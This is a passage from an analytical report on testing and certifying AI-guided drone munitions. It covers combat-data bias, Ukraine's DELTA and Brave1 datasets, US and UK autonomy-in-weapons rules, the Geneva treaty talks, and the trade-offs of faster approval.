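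An average over the fleet can hide a bad build. Suppose 60 per cent of munitions run a build with a wrong-attack rate of 0.5 per cent, 30 per cent run one with a rate of 0.4 per cent and 10 per cent run one with a rate of 2 per cent. The average is 0.62 per cent, which meets a limit of 1 per cent, but a unit whose munitions all run the third build has twice the permitted rate.

The munition's software can check at start-up that its model, settings and camera match an approved combination, and prevent arming if they do not. The army also needs a record of which build each unit has, a deadline for crews to stop using an old build, and a way to restore the previous build if the new one fails.

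Giving a new version to a few units first would reveal obvious faults but not rare ones. If 50 munitions caused no wrong strikes, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

### Why combat records give a biased picture

Combat could in principle provide the large number of trials that range tests cannot, but a munition usually destroys its own record, and a jammed drone sends back no video. Most of the video that is received comes from flights on which the link worked, so it is least useful for judging how the software performs on its own.

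Hits are also more likely than misses to leave a record. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacks hit, and video survives from 80 per cent of the hits and 30 per cent of the misses. The archive will contain 480 hits and 120 misses, a hit rate of 80 per cent instead of the true 60. Analysts can calculate bounds on the true rate only if they know the number of launches. With 1,000 launches, the rate lies between 48 and 88 per cent, because the 400 attacks without video could all have been misses or all have been hits.

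Reporting systems can add to this bias. UK Defence Journal (2026) quotes a description of a Ukrainian system that records the circumstances of each successful engagement so that other units can copy effective counter-drone methods. If nobody records the failures equally well, analysts cannot tell whether a method works or is merely common. Ukrainian soldiers can earn points for reporting distant targets, and more if someone confirms a hit, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*. Confirmation discourages invented hits, but the scheme gives units little reason to document misses.

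Often nobody knows the correct label either. The last frame before impact may show a vehicle under a net, and an analyst who labels it a launcher may be relying on the same blurred image that misled the software. Checking the label usually requires a second drone to film the object before and after the strike, or somebody on the ground.

### How Ukraine collects and shares combat data

Ukraine has considerably improved its records of drone missions in 2026. Early in the year, its battle-management system, DELTA, gained a module called Mission Control, which replaced paper reports. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 150,000 digital reports*, each crew enters the type of drone, the route and the mission. Some units record more. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade* (2026) describes a battalion that records every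 flight, every asset it uses and how much ammunition it uses. These records include the number of attempts, which counts of hits leave out.

The ministry also shares data for training AI through the Brave1 Dataroom. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June, as Hubina reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (2026). The Dataroom contains ordinary and thermal images of aircraft and drones in different weather and at different times of day, mainly to help developers build interceptors.

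Avengers Labs, a second platform, also covers ground targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that the platform holds 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA. In August, Ukraine agreed to give Britain access. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry has since invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for systems that keep working without communications or satellite navigation. To protect its troops, Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release, and the companies cannot download it. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* explains that developers instead submit their training and validation code to the platform.

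The ministry says that a system trained on this data detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, but does not give a false alarm rate or explain how it counted the targets. If "all" means the targets that people marked in the video, the total excludes any vehicle they missed. For example, if people marked 80 of 100 vehicles and the software found 56 of those 80 and none of the other 20, it would score 70 per cent but would have detected only 56 per cent of the vehicles.

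The collection is probably much more useful for training than for measuring reliability. The ministry adds data that has practical value in combat, which suits training but does not produce a representative sample. Many frames also come from the same flights. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* quotes Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying that the images came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, the average is 100 per flight, many of them nearly identical. Because of the delay, the collection could also lack images of the enemy's latest camouflage.

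Because downloads are banned, the ministry could reserve images from some recent flights for testing every submitted model, so that no company could train on them. An independent reviewer would need access to those images to check the labels.

To estimate how often a weapon attacks the wrong object, analysts would need a complete log of launches and results, with "unknown" as a permitted result. The log would also have to record the software build, whether the link worked and what the operator had authorised. Analysts could select some launches at random in advance and send a second drone to film each one. If 300 filmed attacks in varied conditions included no strike on the wrong object, and the second drone established the result every time, they would support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks hit the wrong object. If one attack in 20 were filmed, reaching 300 would take about 6,000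 launches. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gives its figure as a daily total, although only some of those hits will have involved automatic guidance.

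## What evidence do governments require?

Armies will keep a complete log of launches only if they are required to. Official rules also determine who has to test a weapon, who may approve it and what happens after an update. The main US rule is a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The nearest British equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A US Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), would turn much of the US directive into law and add to it.

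| | Directive 3000.09 (US) | S. 4697 (US) | JSP 936 (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding within the department | A proposal, not law | Binding on ministry staff, who may adapt it where they cannot comply |
| Maximum failure rate | None; tests must give "sufficient confidence" | None | None; confidence must match how far users rely on the system |
| Tests on the final hardware | Checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests of the whole weapon | The same | Civil products need tests for military conditions |
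| Monitoring in use | Yes | Yes, "to the greatest extent possible" | Risk owners must judge the evidence throughout the system's life |
| Retesting after updates | Yes | Yes | Part of the same lifelong duty |

Neither US text specifically tells testers to compare the model on the device with the version on the workstation. A realistic test of the whole weapon would normally use the device, but an error that compression introduces in 1 image in 1,000 could easily go undetected in a few dozen flights.

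### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Tests under the directive must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. They must also show that it completes attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. A munition without a communications link cannot receive those instructions, so it must end the attack.

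The directive does not quantify "sufficient confidence". One programme manager could accept 90 per cent reliability while another required 99.9 per cent, which takes about 100 times as many test flights to support. The directive does require the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The department could require each programme to state its own maximum failure rate, the conditions it applies to and the confidence level. A single threshold for all weapons would make little sense, because a wrong choice over open sea is less likely to kill a civilian than one over a town.

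Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

Whether a vision system needs this review depends on its function. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to a reconnaissance drone that marks vehicles for an analyst, even if artillery then fires at them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should also treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Terminal guidance is a semi-autonomous function, so it needs tests but no senior review, while onboard target selection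 usually needs both. The main exception is for weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or unmanned vehicles against objects such as incoming drones while an operator supervises them.

Any design can therefore, in principle, pass the approval procedure. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

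After the first operational tests, the armed services must test any changes to the weapon. They must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The weapon needs a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. A move from desert to snow could therefore require a review even if the software stayed the same.

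Deciding which updates count as substantial is difficult because two versions with the same accuracy can still make different decisions. A programme could define the term in advance, for example as any update that changes more than 1 per cent of decisions on a fixed set of images or mislabels even one more ambulance than the previous version.

### What happens in practice

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026 for which it surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not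 align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, which the review's director distinguished from a formal instruction, so the survey does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. Still, a team that fields a device without planning how to monitor it may find monitoring hard to add later, because the device needs spare memory and a way to return its data.

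Staffing is part of the problem. The division that helps teach these tenets received permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February. The auditors reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks weapons under realistic conditions, has also lost staff. The directive makes it responsible for overseeing test standards, approving the test plans of major programmes and setting standards for data collection after fielding. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying that some of its work was redundant. The order did not change the office's duties under the directive. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether testing has weakened as a result, because there are no published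 findings from reviews that were never carried out.

### Guidebooks, a manual and an overdue revision

The US Department of Defense's two 2025 guidebooks, on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, help testers turn the directive's general requirements into a test programme. They cover topics such as which measures to use, how to combine live flights with simulation, and how runtime assurance can make trials safer. They are guidance, so a programme can choose other methods. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more authority because it is a formal issuance. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

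On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists assurance as one of the order's four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. The order defines assurance as making AI systems reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and protecting them from interference. It also calls for a plan to expand access to computing resources, including an AI test range.

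No new version appears to have been announced publicly by late November, so the January 2023 text is the latest known to be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The definitions matter to an assurer because they determine which weapons need a senior review. If a revision classed more kinds of onboard selection as semi-autonomous, weapons using them would no longer need that review, although their error rates would be the same.

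NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. This fairly describes its policy provisions, which state what tests should achieve and assign other officials to write the detailed guidance. A revision could require minimum evidence, such as results from rerunning all recorded images on the final device after every update.

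### What S. 4697 would add

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. Much of its wording follows the directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. If the bill became law, only Congress could change it.

One addition would prohibit an armed drone whose communications fail or degrade from autonomously selecting and attacking a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The drone could still guide itself through its final approach to a truck that the operator had designated before the link was jammed. A munition that searches an area for any launcher, like the one in the worked assurance case, would probably be illegal.

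The rule is ambiguous because it covers both individual targets and "general classes" of targets that nobody has previously selected. A manufacturer could argue that an operator who approves the class "launcher" before take-off has selected it. But the operator has not selected any particular launcher, so the stricter reading seems more natural. Congress would need to settle this before passing the bill, since the two readings permit very different weapons.

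The bill would also require each system to record target data, decision logic and operator actions in enough detail for a review after an attack. The test director would keep a central record of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour. These records could supply much of the missing evidence about failures in combat. However, the bill makes no special provision for munitions that destroy themselves on impact. These would have to transmit their records before impact, which jamming might prevent, or carry a recorder that survives the explosion.

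Officials would have to write testing guidance that includes a red-team assessment under realistic conditions. They would also develop benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and how well people and machines work together. Any later change to a weapon would require tests showing that critical safety features still worked. The weapon would need a new review if its algorithms or intended environment "materially differ" from the approved ones.

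Some defensive systems would be exempt from the design and review rules, but not the testing rules, if there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception and nobody is likely to die or suffer serious injury. The exemption lists "unmanned aircraft systems", which could mean defences against drones or drones themselves. Defences against drones would fit the context better, but if the term means drones themselves, the exemption would create a large gap in the lost-link rule.

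The defence secretary would have to review weapons already in use and immediately stop using any he could not certify as compliant. But the same clause lets him submit a justification for continued use, so it is unclear how strict the ban would be.

Congress is also considering who should run the tests. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence authorisation bill for the 2027 financial year would allow the Pentagon to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October, only the Senate text contained this provision. A command that both used and tested the weapons would know what troops need, but its testers might hesitate to fail a weapon their own commander wanted quickly.

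A smaller provision requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver of Directive 3000.09, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last.

### How JSP 936 works in Britain

JSP 936 has a much wider scope than the US directive. It covers decision aids, object-recognition software for surveillance, and autonomous vehicles, whether or not they carry weapons. All UK Ministry of Defence staff, from researchers to end users, must apply it in every phase from first concept to disposal. Older systems need to comply as far as possible.

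The policy deliberately gives no scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must be proportionate to how much people rely on it. The "risk owners", the officials responsible for the consequences of failure, judge whether the evidence is adequate. If they cannot resolve an uncertainty, for example because conditions are changing quickly, they must understand it and explain the risk to everyone involved in operating the system.

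Officials also grade the risk of each AI component. If they rate the risk "major" or above, they should record why they chose AI over existing technology, and managers at the appropriate level should agree to that choice. The heads of the ministry's main organisations can delegate authority to Responsible AI Senior Officers, but they remain responsible for compliance and must make sure these officers have suitable qualifications, experience and resources.

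This approach lets one policy cover both a logistics program and a loitering munition, but it depends heavily on individual judgement. Two risk owners could reach opposite decisions from the same 300 test flights without either breaking the rules. Staff who cannot meet a requirement may also adapt it, provided they assess and manage the additional risk. A risk owner under pressure to deliver could use that freedom to approve a weak case, so it matters whether someone independent sees the evidence.

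The most specific requirement for edge devices applies to autonomous systems designed for civilian use. If the ministry buys one, it must identify the "military delta", the difference between the product's original operational design domain and the military one. Testers must then measure any loss of performance, paying particular attention to deliberate enemy interference. For example, a detector that finds 95 per cent of parked lorries in a civilian survey would need new tests on lorries under nets, in smoke and among decoys.

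JSP 936 refers developers to older defence standards for the technical detail. The main one for software, Defence Standard 00-055, covers conventional programs and machine learning. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for the complete system.

### Europe, NATO and the talks in Geneva

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for many civilian AI systems, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same detector for traffic cameras and military drones may have to meet the act's requirements for the traffic version. The paperwork for that version could help an assurer understand the training data, but would provide little evidence of how the detector performs against camouflage or jamming.

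In 2023, NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. In its revised 2024 AI strategy, NATO called for shared testing across member states. Neither step requires a member to certify a weapon before using it.

Worldwide rules could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

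The treaty's review conference, which began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November, left that question open. Governments gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity to start negotiating a binding agreement.

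*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article based on a Reuters account, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks were held under a treaty that has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In October, 163 states, more than the treaty's entire membership, had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. That majority did not produce a mandate in Geneva because a single state could block one there, whereas no state can veto a General Assembly vote.

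Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Its position suggests that a country can rely heavily on drones in a war for survival and still consider common limits acceptable.

No international instrument currently sets a maximum failure rate for autonomous weapons or requires particular tests, monitoring or retesting. International humanitarian law still requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. An army can hardly judge whether using a weapon would comply with those rules without knowing how often the weapon fails.

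### Does careful testing cost lives?

In a speech on 30 September 2026 announcing a new command for autonomous warfare, Hegseth said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). If soldiers are dying in drone attacks that a new interceptor could stop, more may die during each month of testing. Slow tests can also produce worse evidence. The enemy may change its camouflage or jamming before a six-month trial ends, so the results describe conditions that no longer exist. Ukraine's short guidance test with Brave1 reflects this reasoning.

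Two days before the speech, Hegseth had signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials should normally finish legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. If testing shows low or manageable risk, they must grant interim or conditional approval while longer-term paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

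Much of this saves time without discarding evidence. Waiting for a radio frequency or a network permit does not make a detector safer. Repeating a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, may add little. The department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reposted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo does not permit violations of law or compromises to safety.

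Other parts of the memo carry more risk. Officials can repeat a safety review only if a "material change" creates a new risk, and they might not recognise a new compiler or number format as a material change. The memo also requires a written reason for every refusal, and requesters must notify the secretary's office when an application has waited 30 days. These requirements may make it easier for an official who doubts the evidence to approve the system than to defend a refusal.

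Those who want stricter rules emphasise the people a faulty weapon might kill. The Red Cross warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to protect civilians. Weak testing can also harm the army that fields the weapon. Soldiers who rely on an interceptor that misses in fog may be worse off than if they had kept their old defences.

Whether to field a system before testing it properly depends partly on how quickly investigators would find a fault in use. Suppose a new interceptor would prevent 20 deaths a month if it works, and testing it properly would take another three months. There is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault that the tests would find. With the fault, it would prevent no deaths and would kill 30 people a month by attacking the wrong aircraft, until investigators noticed. Waiting for the tests would result in an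 expected 0.9 × 3 × 20 = 54 deaths. If investigators would find the fault after six months of use, fielding the interceptor immediately would result in an expected 0.1 × 6 × 30 = 18 deaths, so fielding it immediately is better. If they would need two years, the expected deaths rise to 0.1 × 24 × 30 = 72, and testing first is better.

The calculation counts every death equally, although commanders and lawyers may weigh the deaths of soldiers and civilians differently. It also requires an estimate of the chance of a fault, which is hardest to make for a new weapon in unfamiliar conditions. But it shows that an army can more easily justify a shorter test if it will discover failures quickly in use. Faster approval therefore requires better monitoring, including an agreed limit on wrong strikes at which the army withdraws the weapon. If a munition sends back no data and destroys its own records,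 a fault may go unnoticed for longer than the estimated two years.
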